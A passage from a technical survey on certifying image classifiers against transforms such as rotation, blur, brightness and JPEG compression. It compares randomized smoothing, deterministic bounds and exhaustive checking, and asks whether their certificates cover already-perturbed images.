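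A proof also holds only for the exact transform it describes. Most of these programs assume bilinear interpolation and fill the empty corners of a rotated image with black. On CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues raised the certified share for rotations of up to 2.5 degrees from 34% to 42% by repeating or mirroring the edge pixels instead of filling with black. Even "bilinear" resizing differs between OpenCV and Pillow, so a proof for one library doesn't carry over to the other. Nearest-neighbour interpolation makes pixel values jump, so the limit L doesn't exist. The programs also treat pixel values as continuous, so a defender whose software rounds them must widen the bounds by half a level.

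These results cover scaling in narrow ranges, but not the other three main triggers that Tan and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues suggest that their training could extend to blur and colour changes. None of the programs handles JPEG compression, whose rounding causes similar jumps.

For JPEG, however, a defender may not need bounds. Balunović and colleagues point out that a transform with finitely many settings produces finitely many images, so the defender can check them all. Common JPEG software offers 100 quality levels, and a square image of 224 pixels a side has 113 whole-pixel sizes from half to full size. Checking every size at every quality takes 11,300 runs of the model per image. This is slow, but it works for a network of any size, as long as the defender uses the same software as the system.

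## How does randomized smoothing certify robustness to transforms?

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks than deterministic verification. It runs the network on many randomly changed copies of an image and takes the most common label. It needs no access to the network's layers and works on full-size ImageNet photographs. But the certificate applies to the vote over the copies, not to a single run of the network.

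### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It starts from any classifier f, the base model. The smoothed model g returns the label that f gives most often when random noise η is added to the image:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P( f(x + η) = c )

The noise changes each pixel value by an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the second most common. Then g gives the same label to every image x + δ whose perturbation has an ℓ2 size below

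R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. The radius R is large when the noise is strong and f still returns the top label much more often than any other. The theorem holds for any f, and R is the largest radius that p_A and p_B alone can guarantee.

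With a ResNet-50 as the base model, this method certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

Transforms change an image by far more than such radii. Brightening a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph by 0.4 changes all 150,528 values by that amount, so the change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.4 · √150,528, or about 155.

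### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter first run the base model on 100 noisy copies to find the likely winning class, then on 100,000 new copies to count how often that class wins. A standard statistical formula turns this count into a lower bound on p_A that is too high at most 0.1% of the time. They set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

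For instance, if 970 of 1,000 copies get the label "tabby cat", the lower bound is about 95%. With 100,000 copies, a share of 95.2% would give the same bound.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is only 0.001^(1/n). The radius therefore can't exceed about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies or 3.8σ with 100,000, however robust the model is.

### Randomising the setting instead of the pixels

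*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a transform's setting. To certify robustness to brightness changes, the defender brightens or darkens each copy of the image by a random amount and takes a vote over the model's predictions. The brightness setting is a single number, so it no longer matters how many pixels the transform changes.

This works if applying the transform twice gives the same result as applying it once with another setting:

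T(T(x; α); β) = T(x; γ), where γ depends only on α and β

Li and colleagues call such transforms resolvable. For brightness, γ is α + β. If someone has already brightened an image by α, the defender's random shifts add to that, so the total shifts are centred on α instead of 0. The theorem for pixel noise covers this kind of displacement, so its formula also applies here, with the brightness shift α in place of the perturbation δ.

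Suppose the random shifts have a standard deviation σ of 0.3, and the base model answers "tabby cat" for 95% of them and one other label for the remaining 5%. Then

R = (0.3/2) · (1.645 + 1.645) ≈ 0.49

No shift of less than about 0.49 in either direction, or 126 of 255 levels, changes the smoothed model's answer.

This limit comes from the worst possible base model, which answers "tabby cat" for every total shift below 0.49 and errs for every shift above it. On the original image, 5% of the random shifts exceed 0.49, which matches the assumed percentages. If an attacker brightens the image by 0.49, half of the total shifts exceed the threshold and the vote is tied. With any smaller change, "tabby cat" still wins, and no other base model with the same percentages fails at a smaller change than this one.

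Contrast is also resolvable, including in combination with brightness. A contrast factor e^k and a brightness shift b turn x into e^k · (x + b). Doing this with settings (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁+k₂) · ( x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂ )

This is again a change of contrast and brightness, but the two brightness shifts no longer simply add, so the certificate needs a separate formula.

The rule fails when a transform loses information. In an ordinary image file, brightening a pixel at level 230 by 102 levels stops at 255, and darkening it by 102 does not restore 230. Li and colleagues leave this cut-off out of their brightness tests, though they describe an extension that treats the lowest and highest allowed values as additional settings. They also count moving an image sideways as resolvable if the software fills the exposed edge with mirrored pixels. Strictly, the software must keep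 the pixels pushed off the opposite edge, because otherwise moving the image right and then left does not restore it.

### Why blur needs a different distribution

Gaussian blur is resolvable because two blurs in a row equal one blur whose squared width is the sum of theirs. For example, blurring with a width of 3 and then 4 gives the same result as blurring once with a width of 5. The natural parameter is therefore the squared width α. It can't be negative, but values drawn from a normal distribution often would be.

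Li and colleagues instead draw α from an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most likely and larger ones become steadily rarer. If its mean is 1/λ, an attacker who first blurs the image by α can make any set of outcomes at most e^(λα) times as likely as before. The answer is safe as long as the base model's errors stay below half of the vote. With p_B set to 1 − p_A, this gives

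(1 − p_A) · e^(λα) < 1/2

Suppose the random blur has a mean squared width of 10 and the base model errs on 5% of the blurred copies. An attacker who adds a blur with a squared width of 20 can multiply this error rate by at most e², or about 7.4, which raises it to 37%. The certificate holds until the bound reaches 50%, at a squared width of 23, or a width of 4.8. In tests with distributions of equal variance, exponential smoothing gave larger certified ranges on average than uniform or one-sided normal smoothing.

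### Rotation and scaling

Rotating a photograph twice by 15 degrees produces slightly different pixels than rotating it once by 30, because the software interpolates twice. Rotation and scaling are therefore not resolvable, so Li and colleagues return to pixel noise for them.

One method rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and computes an ordinary smoothing radius for each result. It then finds an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest sampled image. If M is smaller than every radius, every rotation in the range lies within the certified radius of a sampled image, so the whole range is certified.

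To compute M, they compare images at a second, finer set of angles and bound how fast the distance can change between them, much as DeepG does for single pixels. The model does not need to be run at the finer angles. On CIFAR-10, with 556 main angles and 200 finer ones in each gap, computing M took less than two seconds. The defender can reuse M for any model.

Running the model takes far longer. Testing 10,000 noisy copies at each of 556 angles would require 5.56 million runs for one image. Li and colleagues avoid most of these runs by moving to the next angle as soon as the radius is provably larger than M, and by giving up on the image at the first angle that fails.

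The system must also prepare its images the same way. For rotation, the method blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. "Scaling" again means zooming within a fixed grid.

### The results of 2021

The table gives the percentage of 500 clean test images that the smoothed model labelled correctly with a certificate for the whole range in brackets. The figures come from the version of *TSS* published in 2021.

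| Transform | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 90.6 (width up to 6) | 63.6 (up to 4) | 51.6 (up to 6) |
| Translation | 99.6 (up to 8 pixels) | 80.8 (up to 20) | 50.0 (up to 100) |
| Brightness | 98.2 (±50%) | 87.0 (±40%) | 70.0 (±40%) |
| Contrast and brightness | 97.6 (±50% each) | 82.4 (±40%) | 61.4 (±40%) |
| Rotation | 97.4 (±50°) | 63.6 (±30°) | 30.4 (±30°) |
| Scaling | 97.2 (±30%) | 58.8 (±30%) | 26.4 (±30%) |

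A 2020 method by Fischer, Baader and Vechev had the best earlier figure for rotation on ImageNet, 16%, but that figure held only against one kind of random attack. The blur range for ImageNet includes all the widths that Tan and colleagues used as triggers, but a certificate for a clean photograph doesn't by itself cover a perturbed one.

For colour changes, smoothing also helps against real attacks. When Li and colleagues searched for the worst contrast and brightness changes on ImageNet, an ordinary model's accuracy fell to 0%, while the smoothed model kept 68.4%. For scaling, the ordinary model had 49.8% accuracy under attack and the smoothed model had 36.4%, because the noise had lowered the smoothed model's accuracy so much. A user who cared only about known scaling attacks would have been better off with the ordinary model.

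Deterministic methods have since caught up with smoothing on small images. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, smoothing certified 70.6% of images with a model that was 83.2% accurate, or 85% of the images the model classified correctly. Super-DeepG, a deterministic method, certified 88% of correctly classified images. The networks and test images differed, so this small gap is weak evidence that either method is better.

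### Transforms without a simple formula

Many transforms are neither resolvable nor easy to bound. Examples are zoom blur, which imitates a lens zooming during the exposure, and pixelation, which turns small blocks of the picture into uniform squares. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate such a transform and certify the imitation. The network has the form

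T(x; θ) ≈ H( F₁(θ) + F₂(x) )

F₁ encodes the setting, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns their sum into the transformed image. The sum makes the imitation partly additive, like a brightness shift. To cover the rest, the defender adds a second kind of noise to the sum, inside the network. If F₁ is linear, the certified radius is

R = (1/2M) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ), with M = max √( 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂² )

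Here σ₁ is the strength of the noise on the setting, σ₂ is the strength of the noise inside the network, and D measures how far the imitation is from being additive. The maximum is over all settings in the range. If D is 0, M equals 1/σ₁ and the formula becomes the one for brightness. A larger D shrinks the radius. More noise inside the network offsets this but makes the images harder to classify.

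The table shows the certified accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100 contains tiny photographs in 100 classes.

| Transform | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 95.9 | 39.7 | 27.2 |
| Defocus blur | 89.2 | 25.0 | 13.1 |
| Zoom blur | 93.9 | 44.6 | 14.2 |
| Pixelation | 87.1 | 45.3 | 30.2 |

None of the methods that Hao and colleagues compared with *GSmooth* could certify these four transforms. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, *GSmooth* reached a certified accuracy of 65.6%, five percentage points below *TSS*, which uses a bound designed for rotation.

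The certificate for the real transform depends on how closely the imitation network matches that transform. If their outputs always differ by less than e in ℓ2 norm, the radius for the real transform is at least R · (1 − A·e), where A depends on the imitation network and not on the classifier. This error bound is hard to establish because measuring the error on sample images does not limit it on others, so a defender with only such measurements has good evidence of robustness but not quite a certificate.

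The same approach could in principle cover JPEG compression or resizing to a different number of pixels, but Hao and colleagues did not certify either. Compression would be hard to imitate closely because it rounds values.

### Several transforms at once

Systems often apply several transforms in a row. Li and colleagues showed that the combination of blur, translation, brightness and contrast is still resolvable, and certified 32.8% of ImageNet photographs against all four. The ranges were narrower than for single transforms, with a squared blur width of up to 10, translations of up to 10 pixels, and changes of up to 20% in brightness and contrast.

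Each new combination needed its own derivation. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, replaced this with a numerical procedure for any combination of resolvable transforms. It limits how quickly the smoothed model's probability h for the correct label can fall as the settings move away from "no change". The answer is safe at a setting β, and everywhere on the path leading to it, if

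ĝ(β) < ξ(1/2) − ξ(1 − h)

The function ĝ adds up the fastest possible change along the path, and ξ converts probabilities to the same scale. For a single brightness shift, ĝ(β) is the size of the shift and ξ(h) is σ · Φ⁻¹(h), which gives the earlier formula. For complicated combinations of transforms, the program estimates both functions from random samples, once for each pair of model and transform.

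The method also covers gamma correction, which is resolvable because raising a pixel value to the power a and then b is the same as raising it to the power ab. On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 66% of images for each of two gamma ranges, 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 2, which together contain the settings that Tan and colleagues used. They certified 62% for gamma combined with contrast, and 46% for brightness combined with translations of up to 56 pixels each way.

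Other combinations did much worse. Combining contrast changes with translations of up to 25 pixels reached only 9%, and combining contrast and brightness changes with translations of up to 15 pixels reached 6%. Korzh and colleagues explain that so much randomness often pushes the correct label's probability below one half, where their method can't certify anything.

*TSS* looks weaker in Korzh and colleagues' comparison than in its own published results. They report 28% for *TSS* and 49% for their method on translations of up to 56 pixels each way. Yet Li and colleagues had certified 50.0% for all translations of up to 100 pixels, which includes the range Korzh and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random copies per image, whereas Korzh and colleagues used 1,000, and the smoothing distributions also differed. The newer method's advantage is that it handles more combinations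 of transforms. There is little sign that it certifies more images for transforms that *TSS* already covered.

The stated confidence of 99.9% applies only to the estimate of h. The estimates of ĝ and ξ also have errors, which shrink as the program takes more samples. A strict certificate would have to bound those errors too.

### What the certificate costs

Smoothing makes models less accurate, because they have to classify noisy or distorted copies. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the models from *TSS* on unaltered ImageNet photographs, and the average time to certify one image on a Tesla T4, a mid-range data-centre GPU. For comparison, an ordinary model was 74.4% accurate.

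| Transform | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 59.2 | 46 |
| Translation | 73.0 | 162 |
| Brightness | 72.2 | 45 |
| Contrast and brightness | 72.2 | 326 |
| Rotation | 46.2 | 2,358 |
| Scaling | 50.8 | 1,201 |

Certifying robustness to brightness changes and translation barely reduces accuracy, since people and cameras produce such variation and a model can learn to ignore it. Certifying robustness to rotation and scaling reduces accuracy far more because it relies on pixel noise. For rotation, noise with σ = 0.25 left the model 55.6% accurate, but only 9.8% of images could be certified. Doubling σ raised the certified share to the 30.4% in the earlier table. Doubling it again lowered accuracy to 32.2% and the certified share to 20.0%.

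Classifying an image can take fewer noisy copies than certifying it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter classified an ImageNet photograph with 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds to certify it. But with 100 copies, the system abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. Abstentions fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can increase abstentions without breaking the certificate, but can't readily produce a wrong label this way. Within the certified radius, a perturbation may reduce the correct label's share to just over half. The smoothed model's true answer stays the same, but a vote over a limited number of copies can't establish it, so the system abstains.

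The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. If a company certifies its classifier this way and then runs the base model once per image to save time, the certificate doesn't cover the answers its users receive. Even with the full procedure, up to 0.1% of certificates could be wrong.

### Larger models and larger outputs

The theorem assumes nothing about the base model, so a defender could smooth a vision-language model that picks a label from a fixed list. The obstacle is that a large model must run thousands of times for each image. Free-text answers are even harder to smooth, because a vote requires the model to give the same answer for many copies of the image.

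Certification is harder for networks that give many answers at once, such as segmentation networks, which label every pixel, for example as road, pedestrian or sky. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, point out that the small chances of error add up over the pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 labels, so if each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 50 could be wrong. To be 99.9% sure that all the certificates are correct, the defender has to reduce the failure rate for each pixel to about 2 in 100 million. With 1,000 copies, this lowers the largest possible radius from about 2.5σ to 2.1σ, and pixels with a closer vote may lose their certificates.

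Hashemi and colleagues use conformal inference instead. They apply many random perturbations to the image, score how far each output deviates from what they expect, and set a limit that nearly all the scores fall within. With 999 random perturbations and the limit set at the 990th smallest score, the score for a new random perturbation falls within the limit at least 99% of the time. They applied the method to large segmentation networks for street scenes and medical images.

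A conformal guarantee covers perturbations drawn at random in the same way as the samples. One random perturbation in 100 may still break the limit, and an attacker would search for it. Randomized smoothing covers any setting the attacker chooses within the certified range, because only the defender's noise is random.

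## Do these certificates cover an image that has already been perturbed?

Published certified accuracies do not cover perturbed images. They count the clean test photographs whose labels stay the same under every transform in a range, and a perturbed copy is a different image that needs its own certificate. A defender can compute the same kind of certificate on an incoming image. This rules out a dormant perturbation that a transform in the range would activate, but the certified label may still be wrong. A certificate can guarantee the right label only if it covers every perturbation within a budget combined with every transform in the range. The few published certificates of this kind cover only perturbations more than 200 times smaller than a budget of 8/255 permits on a full-size photograph.

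### Three guarantees

Let x be a clean photograph with true label y, and let x′ = x + δ be the image that arrives. Let Θ be a range of settings, including the one that leaves an image unchanged.

| Guarantee | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Clean-image | f(T(x; θ)) = y for every θ in Θ |
| Received-image | f(T(x′; θ)) = f(x′) for every θ in Θ |
| Joint | f(T(x + δ; θ)) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every θ in Θ |

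The joint guarantee includes the clean-image guarantee as the case where δ = 0, but the clean-image guarantee does not cover x + δ, because it does not include δ. For example, the bounds that Cohen and colleagues compute over an image's rotations may not hold once its pixels change.

The toy cat classifier from the discussion of adversarial training shows the difference. It labels a picture "cat" when its total is positive. For the clean picture, the total is 0.5 · 1 for the sharp detail plus 0.1 for the broad cues. Suppose a blur of strength t, between 0 and 1, multiplies the sharp detail by 1 − t and leaves the broad cues unchanged. The clean picture's total is then 0.5 · (1 − t) + 0.1, which is positive for every t, so the clean-image guarantee holds for every blur.

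An attacker who lowers every cue by 0.2 changes the total to 0.4 · (1 − t) − 0.1. The answer stays "cat" until t reaches 0.75 and is wrong for stronger blurs. Lowering every cue by 0.5 makes the total negative at every t.

| Image | Total without blur | Total at full blur | Can one label be certified for every blur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 | 0.1 | yes: "cat" |
| Every cue lowered by 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | no |
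| Every cue lowered by 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.4 | yes: "not a cat" |

The received-image guarantee correctly fails for the dormant perturbation. But it holds for the perturbation that is active at every setting, even though the label it certifies is wrong. The joint guarantee for every blur holds only if the attacker can change each cue by less than 0.1. Without blur, the classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.4 to each cue.

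Certificates for wrong labels also exist for real networks. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that adversarial images remain adversarial throughout a range of geometric transforms. This is the same proof technique that defenders use, applied to images the model already misclassifies.

### Certifying the image on arrival

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the transform's setting and can't add a perturbation. But their theorems hold for any image, so a defender can apply them to x′ without knowing what the attacker did to it. The same is true of Korzh and colleagues' method.

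If a perturbation is dormant when the image arrives and active at some setting in Θ, the model gives two different labels within Θ, and no valid method can certify the image. A defender who rejects every image without a certificate therefore catches all such perturbations, however much the attacker knows about the defence. With smoothing, this holds except for a small, stated chance of error. Comparing the model's labels at a sample of settings does not guarantee this.

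This policy would also reject many clean photographs. With Li and colleagues' ImageNet models, it would reject up to 30% of them for brightness changes of 40%, up to 48% for blurs of width 6 or less, and up to 70% for rotations of 30 degrees. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the published shares of certified photographs leave out clean photographs certified for a wrong label.

A smoothing certificate applies only to the vote, which can be wrong even when a single run of the model is right. Suppose a perturbation has no effect while the brightness stays within 0.02 of the original, but causes the same wrong label at every other brightness. A single run on the image as it arrives gives the right label. But if the defender smooths the model with random brightness shifts of standard deviation 0.3, about 95% of the copies get the wrong label. The vote is then wrong even at the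 original brightness, with a certified radius of about 0.48. The certificate is valid because the vote doesn't change within that radius, but it certifies the attacker's label.

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) draws a related distinction between a robustness score computed offline on a test set, which describes how the model does on average, and a certificate computed online for the particular image received. The online certificate is especially useful for perturbations with a norm limit. If the model gives the same label to every image within a distance r of the received image x′, and the norm of the perturbation δ is smaller than r, then the clean image x also gets that label, so the perturbation hasn't changed the answer.

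The argument fails if the attacker has rotated the image before sending it. Rotating it back does not restore the original, because the software interpolates a second time. A proof that the received image keeps its label under further rotations therefore doesn't cover the original. To address this, Fischer and colleagues compute bounds on every image that could have produced the received one, then bound the interpolation error over that set. They note that this can take a lot of computation when the image arrives and that tight bounds are hard to get. They class DeepG and similar methods as giving only the offline guarantee.

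When the system itself applies the transform after the image arrives, the defender has the exact starting image. A received-image guarantee requires nothing else, so this case avoids the difficulty.

### Trying every setting

Checking every setting proves the received-image guarantee if all the answers agree. A defender can do this for JPEG. For one encoder with 100 quality levels, it takes 100 runs, plus one for the uncompressed image. Unlike the other methods, exhaustive checking finds a certificate whenever one exists.

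Li and colleagues point out that trying every possibility also works for whole-pixel shifts, including those that fill the exposed edge with black, which their smoothing theorem can't handle. There are about 31,400 such shifts of up to 100 pixels, fewer than the 100,000 random copies they use for smoothing. For this range on ImageNet, they report a certified accuracy of 43.2% for VeriVis, an earlier program that tries every shift, and 50.0% for their own method. Trying every shift finds every certificate that exists, so the gap presumably comes from differences between the models.

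Even some continuous settings produce only finitely many images if the software rounds its output to whole pixel levels. Brightening or darkening an 8-bit image by any amount is then the same as adding or subtracting a whole number of levels. A range of 40% in either direction contains 205 such shifts. Testing them all also covers the cut-off at black and white, which Li and colleagues leave out of their brightness tests.

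Gamma correction takes more runs but works the same way. It gives all pixels of equal value the same new value, so a table with one entry for each of the 256 levels describes it fully. As γ rises from 0.5 to 2, this table changes about 21,700 times, each time because an entry moves to the next level. Testing every version of the table would cover every γ in that range.

Most continuous transforms are much harder to cover this way. Fischer and colleagues note that earlier researchers could enumerate rotations with nearest-neighbour interpolation, where a pixel changes only when its source point crosses into a new cell of the grid. With bilinear interpolation, each of the 150,528 values in a photograph crosses rounding thresholds at its own angles, so the number of distinct images can run into the millions. Without rounding, the number is even larger. Even gamma correction has almost 17 million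 settings if gamma is a 32-bit number between 0.5 and 2.

Combining transforms multiplies the number of runs. Websites often compress an image that someone has already compressed. Two rounds of compression at unknown qualities give 10,000 possible sequences, and three give a million. Pairing each of the 205 brightness shifts with each of the 11,300 combinations of size and JPEG quality counted earlier gives more than two million combinations.

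Unknown preprocessing is harder to handle because the defender can't run software that nobody has identified. Two JPEG encoders can round differently or store colour at different resolutions, so saving the same image at quality 80 can give different results in each. A perturbation that stays dormant at all 100 quality levels of the encoder the defender tested could still become active in a different one.

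Enumerating every possible perturbation cannot provide the joint guarantee either. Within a budget of 8/255, each colour value of a pixel can take up to 17 levels, so the number of possible perturbations of a 224 by 224 colour photograph has more than 185,000 digits.

### Adding a budget for the perturbation

A joint certificate can combine two results from earlier sections. One is a bound on how much a transform can enlarge a perturbation, and the other is a certified radius around the transformed clean image. If R(θ) is the radius around T(x; θ), the joint guarantee holds when

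R(θ) > K · ‖δ‖₂ for every δ within the budget and every θ in Θ

Here K is the enlargement factor for the ℓ2 norm. Blurring has a K of about 1. Area averaging to half size has a K of 0.5, because it replaces each block of four values with their mean. Enlarging an image to 1.5 times its width and height has a K of about 1.5, because it spreads the same perturbation over more pixels.

For a continuous range of rotations, Li and colleagues bound the distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one by M. The radius must also cover M, so the condition becomes R > M + K · ‖δ‖₂, where R is the smallest radius among the sampled images.

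They prove a similar result for a rotation or zoom followed by a brightness change of up to b₀ and a perturbation of ℓ2 size up to r:

R > √( (M + r)² + (σ/σ_b)² · b₀² )

σ is the strength of the pixel noise, and σ_b is the strength of the random brightness shifts. These certificates cover a perturbation added after the transform, but a transform-triggered perturbation is already in the image when the transform is applied. To cover that case, r must be at least K · ‖δ‖₂.

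In practice the defender never has the clean image, but can compute a joint certificate around the received image, x′. Because the clean image lies within the same perturbation budget of x′, the certificate proves that both images get the same label at every transform setting in the range. That label is correct if the model labels the clean image correctly, which no robustness certificate can establish.

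### How far a certified radius reaches

With noise of strength σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the standard smoothing theorem certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 · 2.326, or about 1.16. Comparing this radius with an attacker's maximum-norm budget requires converting the budget to the ℓ2 norm. If each of n values changes by 8/255, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √n · 8/255.

| Colour image | Number of values | ℓ2 size of an 8/255 change to every value | Largest uniform change within a radius of 1.16 |
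|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.8 levels |
| 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 5.4 levels |

On a full-size photograph, the certificate does not cover even a change of one level to every value. Stronger noise doesn't solve this, because the model could no longer recognise anything at the strength required. With 100,000 noisy copies, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, so the radius of 12.2 needed to cover that change would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

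Certificates could cover the perturbation on small images. A radius of 1.7 is possible with σ = 0.5, but only if more than 99.9% of the noisy copies get the same label. The relevant image size is the one that enters the network. A system that shrinks a large upload to 224 pixels a side may still pass on a change of 8 levels in every value, so the ℓ2 size to cover is again 12.2.

This explains a result that might seem to contradict the theorem. Tan and colleagues tested four defences on ResNet50, including randomized smoothing, at a budget of 8/255. Against smoothing, their untargeted attacks succeeded in 53.4% of cases for scaling, 63.7% for blur and 65.4% for gamma correction, while BPA, the existing attack they used for comparison, succeeded in 14.0%. Smoothing was narrowly the best of the four defences against BPA, but the worst against their attacks for blur and gamma correction.

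Tan and colleagues don't give the noise strength or any certified radius. Their budget allows perturbations far larger than any usual certified radius, even before a transform is applied. Enlarging the image by a factor of 1.5 raises the perturbation's maximum ℓ2 norm to about 18. Gamma correction also moves the image itself far beyond such a radius. At γ = 0.5, a uniform mid-grey image moves an ℓ2 distance of about 80.

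The attack would contradict the theorem only if it changed the smoothed model's true prediction within the certified radius, and nothing in these results suggests that it did. The success rates show that a certificate for small perturbations gives little practical protection against much larger ones. Some of the errors may also come from the transforms alone. The study doesn't report how often the smoothed model mislabels clean images after each transform.

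### Joint certificates so far

Li and colleagues published the results closest to a joint guarantee. They certified rotation or zooming together with a brightness change and a perturbation of ℓ2 size up to 0.05. The table compares certified accuracy in per cent with and without the perturbation.

| Images | Range of transforms | Transforms only | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation ±50°, brightness ±20% | 97.0 | 96.6 |
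| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±10°, brightness ±10% | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 26.8 | 26.6 |
| MNIST | zoom ±50%, brightness ±50% | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | zoom ±30%, brightness ±30% | 54.2 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet | zoom ±30%, brightness ±30% | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Adding the perturbation weakens the results only slightly because it is so small. An ℓ2 size of 0.05 allows an attacker to change only 162 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph by one level each. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size 243 times as large. The results show that joint certificates are possible for full-size photographs, but these certificates don't cover the attacks of Tan and colleagues or Zou and colleagues.

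Korzh and colleagues certify combinations of transforms but don't allow for an added perturbation. Their method adds random noise to the pixels only so that the smoothed model changes gradually with the transform settings, which the proof requires. Their combination of four transforms reached 20% on ImageNet, over narrow ranges: shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, blur settings from 1 to 3, brightness changes of up to 10% and contrast changes of up to 5%. A defender can apply this certificate to a received image, but it doesn't show that the model's label for that image is correct.

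In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained networks to withstand perturbations under three norms and certified them deterministically. On CIFAR-10, the budgets were 8/255 in the maximum norm, 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 1.0 in the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. A network trained for the maximum norm alone had a certificate for all three norms on 3.5% of images. Their method raised this to 26.3% when training a network from scratch and 29.3% when adapting an existing one.

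The network trained from scratch also had a certified accuracy of 34.2% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, although its training included no rotations. Training for the maximum norm alone gave 27.8%. Robustness to small pixel changes therefore carries over to rotation to some extent.

However, Jiang and colleagues certify robustness to perturbation and rotation separately, so their results don't cover an image that someone has perturbed and then rotated. As the cat classifier showed, a model can withstand each change alone and still fail when they occur together.

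Studies that combine pixel perturbations with rotations or shifts can still restrict the attacker too much. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that relatively few studies consider combined changes, and it criticises the combination that Tramèr and Boneh studied, a weighted mix of the two. An attacker who puts half the weight on each can use only half the pixel budget and half the range of rotation or shift. A joint guarantee has to cover the full pixel budget together with the full range of rotation or shift.

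For small networks, a defender could extend DeepG or Super-DeepG to the joint guarantee with little new mathematics. Since bilinear interpolation can't enlarge a perturbation in the maximum norm, the defender can shift each lower line down by ε and each upper line up by ε, then verify the network on the wider enclosure. With a budget of 8/255, the example lower line from the earlier section, 0.97 − 0.90θ, becomes about 0.94 − 0.90θ.

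Cohen and colleagues report no such test, and the wider enclosure would make the network much harder to verify. A joint certificate also can't cover more images than the certificate for the perturbation alone, because Θ includes the untransformed image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network in Jiang and colleagues' comparison had a certified accuracy of 36.3% for the perturbation alone.

### Outside every certificate

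A certificate for brightness doesn't rule out a trigger that depends on blur, and separate certificates for brightness and blur don't cover an image that is brightened and then blurred. An attacker who knows the certified range can also choose a trigger setting just outside it.

Li and colleagues tested one of their models on changes its certificates don't cover. They had trained it for combinations of blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, and the test used about 20 kinds of image damage, such as fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity. On ImageNet photographs, it was 21.9% accurate, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary model and 25.7% for one trained with AugMix, a method that mixes altered versions of the training images. On CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than both. No attacker had perturbed these images, so the results don't show how well the model would withstand an attack.

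Small differences between the preprocessing in the proof and in the product can also matter. Li and colleagues describe their extra perturbation as a way to model an attacker who doesn't perform the transform precisely. A defender could use the same allowance for imprecise software, but 0.05 is too little even for ordinary rounding. Rounding the values of a 224 by 224 photograph to whole levels changes it by about 0.44 in the ℓ2 norm, almost nine times the allowance. Some images have a certified radius large enough to cover this, but the defender has to check each one.

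The network's arithmetic is another source of error. Most proofs treat its calculations as exact, but computers round after nearly every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from the one the verifier assumed, so the product's scores can differ slightly from those in the proof. For an ordinary network this usually matters only when two labels have almost equal scores, but someone who designs a network's weights could make the difference large on purpose. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) address the difference between the mathematical network and the program that runs it.

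Trying every setting on the deployed system largely avoids both problems, because the defender tests the same encoder, rounding and arithmetic that will process the image. The result holds only until someone updates the software or moves the model to different hardware.
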